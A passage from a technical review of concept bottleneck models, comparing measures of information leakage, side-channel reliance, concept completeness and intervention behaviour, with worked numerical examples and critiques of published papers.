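| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL correlated more strongly with the intervention score than the OIS did in all eight rows, and its correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in each. ICL's correlation was slightly weaker than the OIS's in three rows and significant in only five, although Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores systematically outperform the OIS. On HAM10K, one of the two real datasets, CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the intervention score.

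These correlations don't show whether CTL predicts anything that a developer couldn't already predict from the model's settings. The models differed in λ and in whether they used probabilities or logits, and both choices affect leakage. A fairer test would check whether CTL predicts the effect of interventions better than these two settings do.

The intervention score is also an imperfect standard because a good result doesn't rule out leakage, although Parisini and colleagues regard a bad result as proof of it.

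### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to identify four causes of leakage.

The first is a low λ. Leakage fell as they raised λ but levelled off above zero. When λ was about 10 or more, the models often failed to learn the label well, and leakage sometimes rose again.

The second is a concept format that can hold more information than the concept itself. Models that used logits leaked more than models that used probabilities, except at low values of λ, where both leaked about equally. Raising λ reduced leakage less in the models that used logits.

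The third is an incomplete concept set. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, which cut the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts from 100% to 84% on CUB and to 66% on 3dshapes. They trained models at three values of λ for each dataset, and leakage was higher with the incomplete set in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

The fourth is a label predictor that is too simple. They changed three synthetic tasks so that no linear layer could compute the label from the true concepts, and leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. A high λ generally didn't make up for this.

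Missing concepts and an overly simple label predictor can also reduce a bottleneck's accuracy. Leakage can recover some of that accuracy, so a soft model that matches a black box despite having few concepts may be relying on leakage. A linear label predictor is easy to read, but it can make the concept scores it uses harder to interpret. Parisini and colleagues therefore advise training several label predictors on the true concepts before building the full model. If even a complex predictor does badly, the concepts are probably incomplete, and raising λ is unlikely to prevent leakage.

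### Concept embeddings

Concept embedding models give the label predictor a vector for each concept, but training checks only the probability attached to that vector. The vector can therefore hold any amount of extra information, as long as the probability is correct.

CTL doesn't work directly on these vectors because the error in estimating mutual information depends on how many numbers a representation contains. Subtracting an estimate for a single true value from one for a long vector would therefore be misleading. Parisini and colleagues calculated how much information each vector carries about the label, as a share of the label's entropy, and compared concept embedding models with one another. This figure includes legitimate information as well as leakage, since the true concept also carries some information about the label.

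Parisini and colleagues found that models whose vectors carried more information about the label were more accurate, while concept accuracy was unrelated to label accuracy. They also point to an earlier result on CUB, where removing up to 90% of the concepts left label accuracy almost unchanged. Both findings suggest that much of the accuracy comes from information that the concept names don't describe. They conclude that these models still face the trade-off between explainability and accuracy, and favour accuracy.

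Stronger concept supervision made the vectors better at predicting both their own concepts and the other concepts. But CTL and ICL fell when they were calculated on the probabilities alone. A developer who checked only the probabilities, which are what the reader sees, would conclude that leakage was disappearing when it was moving into the vectors.

Parisini and colleagues also identified a form of leakage they call alignment leakage. An intervention selects whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the concept's true value. Because training includes such interventions, the model can lower its loss by putting more information about the label in the matching vector than in the other. Intervening would then improve predictions partly by adding information about the label. They found alignment leakage in models trained on TabularToy and CUB, but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or HAM10K.

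### A code split between two concepts

CTL is computed on one concept at a time, and ICL on two, so they can miss information that appears only when the label predictor combines several scores. For example, suppose a label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two concepts are unrelated to it and to each other. Let r be an irrelevant fact about the photograph, such as whether the background is bright (1) or dark (0), with both equally common. Let s equal r when the label is 0 and the opposite of r when the label is 1. The first score encodes its own concept by which side of 0.5 it falls on, and r by its exact value, as in the opening example. The second score encodes its own concept and s in the same way.

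Each score alone gives no information about the label, because r and s are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the label is, so both CTL values are 0. The ICL is also 0, because r and s agree exactly half the time. But the label is the XOR of r and s, meaning it is 1 exactly when they differ, so the two scores together determine it. Neither score gives any information about the other concept, so the OIS would also be 0 apart from estimation error, and the code wouldn't raise the NIS.

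Only a nonlinear label predictor, such as the small network in Koh and colleagues' x-ray model, could use this code. However, a linear layer can combine many weak clues. Suppose there are 101 concepts unrelated to the label, and the exact value of each score contains an independent clue that agrees with the label 60% of the time. Each clue carries 0.03 bits of information about the label, so the average CTL is 0.03, but a majority vote of all 101 clues gets the label right 98% of the time.

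### Measuring all the concepts together

Makonnen and colleagues measure the extra information in the whole set of scores at once:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

This is how much the predicted concepts reduce uncertainty about the label when all the true concepts are already known. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had already defined leakage in nearly the same way, as the information that soft concepts add to hard ones. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. Their estimate of leakage is the difference between the two classifiers' average losses.

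For the split code, the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the scores remove it, so the measure is 1 bit. In practice, the measure will detect the code only if the second classifier can learn XOR.

Makonnen and colleagues generated data in which they controlled how much information leaked, but they didn't test such a code. Their estimates generally rose and fell with the actual leakage, though the results depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, even though an amount of information can't be negative. In a preliminary test on jointly trained soft models, also with synthetic data, estimated leakage fell as λ rose.

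Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, also pool the concepts. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers, one on predicted concepts and one on true ones, using the first concept, then the first two, and so on. Their score, LEAK, averages how much better the classifier with predicted concepts does, scaled so that the maximum is 1. It would detect the 101 weak clues but miss the split code, because no weighted sum of the code's two scores correlates with the label.

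*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests to check whether a model uses the extra information. The first compares the model's accuracy when it uses its own concept scores with its accuracy when it receives all the true concepts. The second shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, any accuracy above chance must come from other information. In these tests, Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free design leaked strongly, and the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

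The next table applies the measures to the two constructed codes. The values follow from the definitions and assume perfect estimation.

| Measure | Split code | 101 weak clues |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0 | 0.03 |
| ICL | 0 | Below 0.001 |
| OIS | 0 | 0 |
| LEAK | 0 | Large |
| I(y; ĉ \| c) | 1 bit | About 0.9 bits |
| Accuracy with own scores / true concepts | 100% / 50% | 98% / 50% |

The main per-concept scores can't detect the split code, though other published measures can. Parisini and colleagues' intervention score would also fail to detect it, because a label predictor trained on the true concepts would reach only 50% accuracy too, making the difference 0.

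*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) proposes a measure called Irrelevant Concept Contribution. The paper describes it as the first direct measure of leakage in these models, although Parisini et al. and Makonnen et al. had published theirs six months earlier. A measure of what irrelevant concepts contribute might detect the split code, since neither of the two concepts is related to the label.

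Makonnen and colleagues' measure, I(y; ĉ | c), misses leakage when the true concepts determine the label, because H(y | c) is then 0 and the measure is 0 for every model. CUB comes close to this case, since a label predictor trained on its true concepts gets every species right. There, a score for "black wings" that also encoded the species would have a high CTL but add nothing to I(y; ĉ | c). Using both measures would cover more cases than using either alone.

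A model can also score well on leakage because it doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports CTL and ICL for four designs, from one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and a probabilistic design 0.108. An energy-based design had the lowest CTL, at 0.002, and an ICL of 0. It predicts the label from the image, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information.

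## Whether the prediction depends on the concepts

A model may leak almost nothing through its concepts because it barely uses them. One example is the energy-based model in *Measuring What Matters*, which had the lowest leakage of the four designs. It sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, using physical features such as a square head as concepts.

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024) had introduced this design in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*. Its networks compute energies, which are numbers that are low when two things fit together. For an image x, the model searches for the concepts c and the label y with the lowest total energy:

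E(x, y) + λ₁E(x, c) + λ₂E(c, y).

The first term links the image directly to the label, so the model can predict a label without using the concepts. In the robot experiments, λ₂, the weight on the link between concepts and label, was 0.01 when the model made its predictions. If E(x, y) is 1 for Glorp and 3 for Drent, while E(c, y) is 9 for Glorp and 2 for Drent, the model would predict Drent from the concepts alone. But with λ₂ applied, the two terms add up to 1.09 for Glorp and 3.02 for Drent, so the model predicts Glorp, which has the lower total.

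The researchers also took the model with a concept list that left out some foot shapes and retrained it without the concept terms in the loss. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points, so learning the concepts had made the model less accurate. CTL and ICL can't detect this problem because they depend only on the concept scores and the true labels, not on how the model uses the scores.

### Predicting with and without the side channel

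The direct link from image to label is a kind of side channel. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) measures how often a model gives the same answer without its side channel. If z is the information in the side channel, the model's usual prediction, called default mode, is

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z),

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. Bottleneck mode replaces p(z | x) with p(z), which is the same for every image. For example, z can always take its average value from the training set. The score is

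SIS = (number of test images with the same answer in both modes) / (number of test images).

In the toy raven example, the concepts gave raven a total of 3.10 and crow 3.60. Suppose the model also has a side channel that adds 0.90 to raven's total for this photograph and 0.20 on average. In default mode, the model predicts raven, by 4.00 to 3.60. In bottleneck mode, which uses the side channel's average, it predicts crow, by 3.60 to 3.30. Because the predictions differ, this photograph lowers the SIS.

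A model that always predicts "crow" has an SIS of 100%, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model also has an SIS of 100%, even if its concepts leak, because it has no side channel to remove.

An SIS measured on a sample of test images is an estimate. Debot and Marra bound its error with Hoeffding's inequality. For N images, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this bound to 5% for 1,000 images gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points. If the measured SIS is 60%, the 95% interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. The paper gives 58% to 62%, but an interval that narrow would require about 4,600 images.

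Papers that report accuracy in both modes but not the SIS still give a limit on it. When the two modes give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only images on which they disagree can contribute to a difference in accuracy. Therefore

|accuracy in default mode − accuracy in bottleneck mode| ≤ 1 − SIS.

If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% without the side channel, the modes disagree on at least 20% of images, and the SIS is at most 80%. But a small gap in accuracy doesn't guarantee a high SIS. Two modes that are each 80% accurate could make their mistakes on different images and disagree on 40% of all images.

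The same reasoning applies to the energy-based model, which switches to predicting the label from the concepts once someone intervenes. *Measuring What Matters* intervened with the model's own concept predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, so the intervention corrected nothing. Accuracy on the affected robots still fell by 11.2 percentage points on average with the concepts that actually determined the robots' types, and by 44.5 points with concepts labelled by CLIP. The answers with and without the direct link must have differed for at least those shares of the affected robots. A standard concept bottleneck model with the true concepts lost no accuracy in this test.

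### Why a linear layer may need the side channel

In Debot and Marra's XOR example, where the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is present, a linear layer needs the side channel. This is because it adds a fixed weight for each concept that is present, plus a constant, so its scores always satisfy

score(only A) + score(only B) = score(both) + score(neither).

To get every case right, both scores on the left would have to be above the cut-off and both on the right below it, which is impossible if the two sums are equal.

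A side channel can solve the problem with two neurons, one for "A but not B" and one for "B but not A", which the linear layer only has to add. If the layer uses only these neurons, it gives the same answer for every image in bottleneck mode, so the SIS is 50% when all four cases are equally common. Even the best linear layer gets only three of the four cases right in bottleneck mode, so a model that is always right in default mode can't have an SIS above 75%.

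The same problem arises in MNIST-Addition, where a model must add two handwritten digits. The concepts are the identities of the two digits, so they determine the sum. But 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 make 7, while 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 do not, so by the XOR argument a linear layer can't decide whether the sum is 7. In Debot and Marra's experiments, models with a linear label predictor were accurate only when they depended heavily on the side channel.

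This result depends on how the model chooses its answer. Debot and Marra's models decide separately whether each possible sum is correct. A linear layer that instead chose the sum with the highest score could add perfectly. If s is the total of the two digits, the layer could give each possible sum k a score of 2ks − k², which is highest when k = s. For the digits 3 and 4, the sums 6, 7 and 8 would score 48, 49 and 48.

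### Training a model to rely less on its side channel

Debot and Marra tested five designs, two with a neural network as label predictor and three with a linear layer or logical rules. The models trained only for accuracy had a low SIS. Even the models with neural networks had a low SIS on MNIST-Addition, where they could have computed every sum from the concepts. The usual training objective doesn't penalise using a side channel, whether or not the model needs it.

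They therefore added a penalty. For each training example, the model maximises

log p(y | c, x) + α log p(c | x) − β × DIV,

where DIV is the distance between the label probabilities in default and bottleneck mode, and α and β set the weight on the concepts and on the penalty. One possible distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If default mode gives raven 90% and crow 10%, and bottleneck mode gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.3, although the SIS counts the two answers as the same. Training needs a distance like this because a small change to the model's weights usually leaves the number of matching answers unchanged.

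With the penalty, the models with neural networks solved MNIST-Addition accurately without relying on the side channel. A design that chooses from a set of learned rules did badly at first, though its rules could have expressed the task. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, it achieved near-perfect accuracy and independence from the side channel. Its earlier trade-off was therefore due to how it learned its rules.

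On CelebA, the models predicted whether a person was male, young or attractive from the remaining facial attributes, which don't fully determine the answers. More independence generally reduced accuracy, but adding the penalty could reduce it only slightly. The most accurate linear model trained with the penalty reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% for the most accurate one without it. When predicting "young", the model without the penalty gave many of its largest weights to unnamed neurons, whereas the model with it gave its largest weights to named attributes such as grey hair.

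Debot and Marra also switched off the side channel at random during training, which raised the SIS, but by less than the penalty did.

Part of the improvement in SIS may come from how Debot and Marra ran the comparison. Models with the penalty learned a replacement value for the side channel during training. For most designs without the penalty, they replaced the side channel with its average value at test time, which the label predictor might never have encountered. Some answers could therefore have changed because the input was unfamiliar, rather than because useful information was lost.

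### How much information the concepts leave out

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) had proposed a different measure, the completeness score, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

C is the information that the concepts carry about the label, divided by the information that the concepts and the image together carry about the label. Suppose an image shows one of eight equally common classes, and two binary concepts sort the classes into four pairs. If the image always reveals the class, C is 2 bits divided by 3 bits, or 0.67. The PyC tutorial's "completeness" is instead a ratio of performances.

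To estimate C, Havasi and colleagues train a model with a side channel, along with a small network that guesses the side channel's content from the concepts. They then compare how well the model predicts the label with the guessed content and with the actual content. On hospital records and CUB, C rose towards 1 as they gave the models more groups of concepts. On CUB, it reached 1 while adding concepts still improved the accuracy of predictions from the true concepts. Havasi and colleagues explain that a concept label can describe something that isn't visible in the photograph, such as the colour of a bird's belly. Such a concept helps to identify the species but doesn't replace any information in the image, so it leaves C unchanged.

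Havasi and colleagues also treat completeness as a sign of how much a model relies on its side channel. Debot and Marra object that a side channel may determine every answer even if it contains only information already in the concepts. The next table gives exact values for three constructed models.

| Model | Completeness | SIS |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts determine the label, and the model uses only them | 1 | 100% |
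| XOR, with the answer taken entirely from the side channel | 1 | 50% |
| Eight classes and two concepts, with the side channel unused | 0.67 | 100% |

Completeness is defined as a property of the concepts and the data, while the SIS is a property of a trained model. However, the estimate of completeness also depends on the model. For the last model in the table, the estimate would be 1 instead of 0.67, because that model doesn't use its side channel and so makes the same predictions whether the channel's content is guessed or actual.

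Debot and Marra give another example, a design whose side channel produces a logical rule for each image. If the rule is "always answer yes", the concepts have no effect on the answer. Completeness can still be high, because a network could have produced the same rule from the concepts.

### When the concept layer cancels out

Even without a side channel, a model's answers may hardly depend on which concepts are in the list. In many designs that use CLIP or a similar model, each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image vector f(x), and each class score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. If W_c and W_f are the two tables of weights, the class scores are

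W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x), where W = W_f W_c.

The whole model is therefore equivalent to a linear classifier on the image vector. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linearity problem.

Suppose the image vector contains two numbers, a and b, and the score for a species is 4a − b. One model could calculate this from the concepts "red belly" = 2a + b and "hooked beak" = a − b, with weights of 1 and 2. Another could use "long tail" = a + b and "hooked beak" = a − b, with weights of 1.5 and 2.5. The two models would give the species the same score on every photograph but explain it differently.

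To test how much the concept list matters, Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" or with words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the linear models were still more than 85% accurate. A linear classifier trained directly on the image vectors reached 91.3%.

The algebra still allows the choice of concepts to matter. If there are fewer concepts than numbers in the image vector, W can't take every form, and setting most of the weights in W_f to zero restricts it further. But Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, and their ResNet-50 image vectors have 2,048 numbers, so the length of the list didn't limit the classifier.

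To fix this, they compute the concept scores with two linear layers and a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with 0. With this change, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points, but the model was still far more accurate than chance (1%).

Tapli and colleagues say that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concepts. But a network with a ReLU can still compute a linear function, since max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u. The drop in accuracy is evidence that these models depended more on their concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that every model with a ReLU will.

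The ReLU also lowered accuracy when the concepts were relevant. Tapli and colleagues recovered some of that accuracy by training the label predictor to imitate the ordinary linear classifier, which raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%. They warn that researchers still need to check these models for leakage, since imitating a black box may lead the models to encode information that the concept names don't describe.

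They also propose a check on the concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them into shares that add up to 1 and calculate the entropy, which has a maximum of ln 100, or about 4.61, when all the shares are equal. On ImageNet100, the entropy averaged 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for words from Roman law. On CUB, it averaged 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for the Roman law words, so the check barely separates the two.

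### Random words

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) had already reported that 512 random phrases of one to five English words worked as well as 512 attributes from GPT-3 for classifying CUB's birds. With 64 random phrases, accuracy dropped sharply. Srivastava and colleagues' theorem on random concept weights helps explain both results, because its upper bound on the error shrinks as the number of concepts grows.

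A filter for badly learned concepts, like the one in Oikarinen and colleagues' design, may not remove random words. CLIP gives a meaningless word like "yeoxs" a consistent score for each image, so a neuron can learn to predict that score. By contrast, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* had to turn this filter off when it shuffled CLIP's scores among the images, because the filter would have removed every concept.

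### Accuracy at a fixed number of concepts

Since random concepts do worse when there are few of them, Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing models that use the same small number. They define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in the label predictor) / (number of classes).

In the toy example, raven has three nonzero weights and crow has two, so the NEC is the average, 2.5. De Santis and colleagues' NCC applies the same idea to the contributions in each decision instead of the weights for each class.

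Srivastava and colleagues report accuracy at an NEC of 5, which they chose so that a person could easily inspect every concept behind a decision. They also report accuracy averaged over six NEC levels from 5 to 30. To reach a chosen NEC, they train the label predictor with a penalty on its weights, relax the penalty until the number of nonzero weights is close to the target, and then remove the smallest remaining weights.

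The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5. The random models have untrained concept layers. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Image network | Random concepts | Oikarinen and colleagues | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
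| CUB | ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

When the number of concepts is limited, random concepts are at least 21 percentage points less accurate than VLG-CBM's with CLIP as the image network. With ResNet-18 on CUB, random concepts come within 7 points of VLG-CBM and beat Oikarinen and colleagues' design by 15. This is probably because the network had already been trained to recognise CUB's species, so a few random mixtures of its outputs were enough to tell them apart. High accuracy at an NEC of 5 is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline for the same image network.

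Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether showing only the top five concepts of a less sparse model is a good substitute for a low NEC. On CUB, they kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the answers from Oikarinen and colleagues' design, and 81% and 98% of the answers from two others. For VLG-CBM, which already had an NEC of 5, it changed 0.12%. A list of the top five concepts can therefore leave out much of what determined the answer.

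A low NEC limits how many scores a class uses, but not how much information each score contains. Suppose the species in CUB are numbered from 1 to 200, and a single concept score, s, equals the number of the species in the photograph. A label predictor could give each species k a score of 2ks − k², the formula that solved the addition task. The predictor would identify every species correctly with an NEC of 1, whatever the concept was called. VLG-CBM's success with "bird pizza" was a milder case of the same problem.

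*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports the NEC alongside accuracy on five datasets, with values between about 25 and 34 for models based on ResNet-50. Random concepts are more competitive at these values than at an NEC of 5. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates accuracy at set NEC values, such as 5, 10 and 20, by interpolating between models with slightly more and slightly fewer concepts.

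Harder tasks may need more concepts than a low NEC allows. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) point out that a model with one long list may use vehicle concepts such as "doors" to recognise cats. They arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own short list of concepts. The probability of a class is based on the product of the probabilities of the branches that lead to it, so concepts elsewhere in the tree have little influence. But each branching point is still a linear classifier on CLIP's image vector, so the linearity problem remains there. The protection against meaningless concepts comes from keeping each list short.

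## What happens when a person corrects a concept

If a model uses its concepts, correcting a wrong one should usually improve its answer. Researchers call this property intervenability. They can measure it from the model's behaviour, without estimating how much information a score contains. Espinosa Zarlenga values it because it can distinguish a model that uses its concepts from one that displays them but reaches its answer another way.

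### The intervention curve

An intervention curve plots a model's accuracy against the number of concepts a researcher has corrected. It starts at the model's accuracy with no corrections and ends at its accuracy with every concept corrected. The area under the curve gives a single number for comparing models.

The toy raven example shows what can happen along the way. The bird is a raven, and all three concepts are really present.

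| Concepts corrected so far | Raven total | Crow total | Probability of raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.60 | 38% |
| Black wings | 3.20 | 3.80 | 35% |
| Black wings, heavy beak | 3.60 | 3.80 | 45% |
| All three | 6.00 | 3.00 | 95% |

Raising "black wings" from 0.95 to 1 makes the model slightly more confident in the wrong species, because black wings count more towards crow. In this order, the answer becomes correct only after the third correction, but if the birder starts with "large body", it becomes correct after the first.

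Galliamov and colleagues found that the accuracy of their models rose steadily as they corrected more groups of concepts, and took this as a sign of minimal leakage. Parisini and colleagues dispute that kind of inference. They say that poor performance under intervention, as a test for leakage, has "perfect specificity" but "poor sensitivity", meaning that a bad result always indicates leakage but a good result doesn't rule it out.

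Their intervention score, S, is how far accuracy at the end of the curve falls below that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts. Because S uses only the end of the curve, the order of corrections doesn't affect it.

A leaking model can easily get a perfect S of 0. In the earlier example of leakage, a single concept had scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which revealed the label exactly. Suppose the label predictor treats a corrected value of 1 like 0.9 and a corrected value of 0 like 0.1. Its accuracy then falls from 100% to 75% after correction. A label predictor trained on the true concept would also reach 75%, so S is 0 even though the fall is visible in the curve.

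In concept embedding models, even the curve can fail to show leakage, because correcting a concept selects a vector that still contains the leaked information. Parisini and colleagues found that such models could leak heavily and still have an intervention score of 0.

A bad result can occur without leakage. Suppose a label is 1 when at least two of three unrelated concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time. The model scores concept A as 0.6 when it is present and 0.4 when it is absent, but scores B and C as exactly 1 or 0. Its label predictor computes 5A + B + C and answers 1 if the total exceeds 3.5. This always gives the right answer, because A contributes either 3 or 2. Correcting A's score to 1 or 0 changes its contribution to 5 or 0, which outweighs B and C together. Accuracy falls to 75% and S is 0.25, although no score carries information beyond its own concept.

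This problem arises because the label predictor never received a 1 or a 0 for A in training. Koh and colleagues' rule for logits would avoid it by setting a corrected concept to a high or low value from its training range. Debot and Marra list unfamiliar inputs among the things that affect intervenability, along with the model's architecture and how much it uses its concepts.

### What else moves the curve

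Concept embedding models respond only mildly to corrections unless they are trained with them, usually by setting a random 25% of their concepts to the true values during training. This training may teach the label predictor to use corrected concepts. It may also cause the alignment leakage that Parisini and colleagues identified, in which training puts more information about the label into the vector that a correction will select. Both would increase accuracy after corrections, but only the first would mean that the model makes better use of the concept itself.

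The order of corrections also matters. For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one alone improved accuracy on a validation set, then used that order for every patient. For the birds, they chose groups of concepts at random. If a part of the bird was hidden, they set that part's concepts to absent, even though the training labels gave every bird its species' usual attributes. Some of these corrections therefore contradicted what the model had learned.

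*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares several rules for choosing the next concept, since each correction takes an expert's time. They choose different concepts in the raven example:

- The most uncertain concept is "heavy beak", with a score of 0.60. Correcting it leaves the answer at crow.
- The concept that contributes most to the prediction is "black wings". Correcting it makes the answer slightly worse.
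- The concept with the largest error is "large body". Correcting it fixes the answer, but a person can apply this rule only by already knowing the true concepts.
- The concept whose correction should change the prediction most, averaged over its possible values, is also "large body". This rule doesn't require the true concepts, but the model has to try out each correction first.

Two researchers who use different rules can therefore draw different curves for the same model.

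The curve also depends on the side channel and the concept list. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. Hybrid models with a small side channel still improved with corrections, but corrections barely affected a hybrid with 500 unnamed numbers. With all 112 concepts, all the leaky models tested improved, though some improved much less than a model with little leakage. A curve measured on a complete concept list may therefore be a poor guide to how the same design behaves with an incomplete one.

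### The defence of leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a fault to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is a mistake:

1. Real concept lists are usually incomplete.
2. With an incomplete list, a model can be accurate only if other information reaches its label predictor.
3. If that information is sufficient and localised, it need not spoil corrections.
4. Without a definition of explainability, nobody can test the claim that such a model is less explainable.

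For premise 1, Espinosa Zarlenga points out that even models with automatically generated concept lists tend to be less accurate than black-box models. De Santis and colleagues have since reduced that gap to a few percentage points on some datasets. But such methods need concepts that people can put into words and a general-purpose model that recognises them, which specialised fields may lack.

Premise 2 nearly restates the definition of "incomplete", but the case for leakage also depends on accuracy being worth the loss of interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. By contrast, Parisini and colleagues advise against using a concept-based model for a task if the concepts are incomplete and nobody can add more.

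Premise 3 relies on a definition of benign leakage. Split each concept's representation into a part that a correction changes, c̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. Let R be all the remainders together, and let the subscript −i mean "all concepts except i". Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders supply all the information about the label that the image contains and the true concepts lack.
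- **Localisation:** I(Y; c̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). For someone who knows everything else in the model, the correctable part of a concept adds as much information about the label as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In the earlier example of eight classes and two concepts, the concepts supply two of the three bits needed to identify the class. A side channel that supplies only the missing bit meets both conditions, provided the model predicts the concepts correctly. A side channel that stores the whole class is also sufficient, but it isn't localised. Each true concept should add one bit of information about the class, but it adds none when the side channel already identifies the class. A label predictor could then ignore the concepts, so correcting them would not change the predicted class.

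Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that even benign leakage doesn't guarantee that corrections help, because the result also depends on how the label predictor uses the leaked information.

### The intervention loss

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to training. It is the average label loss after someone has corrected every concept:

L_int = average of label loss(f(g(x | C := c)), y),

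where g(x | C := c) is the output of the concept predictor with all the true concepts filled in. For a concept embedding model, computing it added about 10% to the training time.

Minimising this loss also maximises sufficiency, under two assumptions. The label predictor must be flexible enough, and a correction must replace the concept part while leaving R alone. The lowest loss that the label predictor can then reach is

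H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y; R | C), the information that the remainders add.

Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation even though the loss doesn't directly enforce it, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. When the true concepts are already in known positions, reading them there is simpler than encoding them again in the side channel.

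Experiments partly support this. Several leaky models that had barely responded to corrections on the 22-concept version of CUB responded strongly when trained with the intervention loss. But Espinosa Zarlenga also chose the loss's weight using the area under the intervention curve on validation data, so both training and selection favoured good curves.

The intervention loss also worked on a black box. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned a concept to each of 22 neurons near the end of an ordinary network, and set those neurons to the concepts' true values when computing the loss. Nothing else in training linked the neurons to those concepts. The trained network's accuracy rose with corrections, and the neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, which is evidence for localisation. However, the neurons were not a bottleneck, so the network could still reach its answer through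 unnamed ones. A model can therefore have a good intervention curve without basing its answers mainly on named concepts.

In other designs, a correction overwrites the leaked information. On an animal dataset, using only 9 of its 85 concepts, a jointly trained model with soft concepts and the intervention loss was more accurate before any corrections than an independently trained one. Its accuracy then fell as the first corrections replaced the scores that had carried the extra information.

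### The hybrid model with 22 concepts

The main evidence for premise 4 is a comparison between two models trained on the 22-concept version of CUB, both with a linear label predictor. One is a hybrid with 500 unnamed numbers, trained with the intervention loss. The other is an independently trained model with no side channel, which Espinosa Zarlenga treats as non-leaky.

| | Hybrid | Non-leaky model |
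|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Top five weights per species shared with a non-leaky model | 4.31 | 4.45 |

The last row compares the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid shares an average of 4.31 of these five with the non-leaky model, almost as many as two non-leaky models share when they differ only in their random starting values. A hybrid trained without the intervention loss shares only 2.01.

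The hybrid also has a larger area under its intervention curve. By the measures researchers usually report, it is therefore about as explainable as the non-leaky model, or more so, and much more accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone would call only one of them interpretable.

The shared weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because a weight's effect depends on the size of the number it multiplies. The concept scores lie between 0 and 1, but the unnamed numbers have no fixed range. Multiplying all the unnamed numbers by 100 and dividing their weights by 100 would leave every prediction unchanged, yet it could push those weights out of the top five. Many small contributions can also add up to more than a few large ones. If five concepts contribute 1 each and 500 unnamed numbers contribute 0.1 each, the concepts add 5 to the total and the unnamed numbers add 50. Comparing contributions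 instead of weights, as De Santis and colleagues' NCC does, would solve the scale problem, and counting all the contributions would include the small ones.

The 22 concepts can fully explain why the non-leaky model gave its answer, right or wrong, because nothing else reached the label predictor. The hybrid's concepts can't fully explain its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the hybrid loses nothing by comparison, because with an incomplete list even a non-leaky model can only partly explain its predictions. But this confuses explaining the model's answer with explaining why a bird belongs to its species, which the 22 concepts can't fully do.

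### Corrections that do harm

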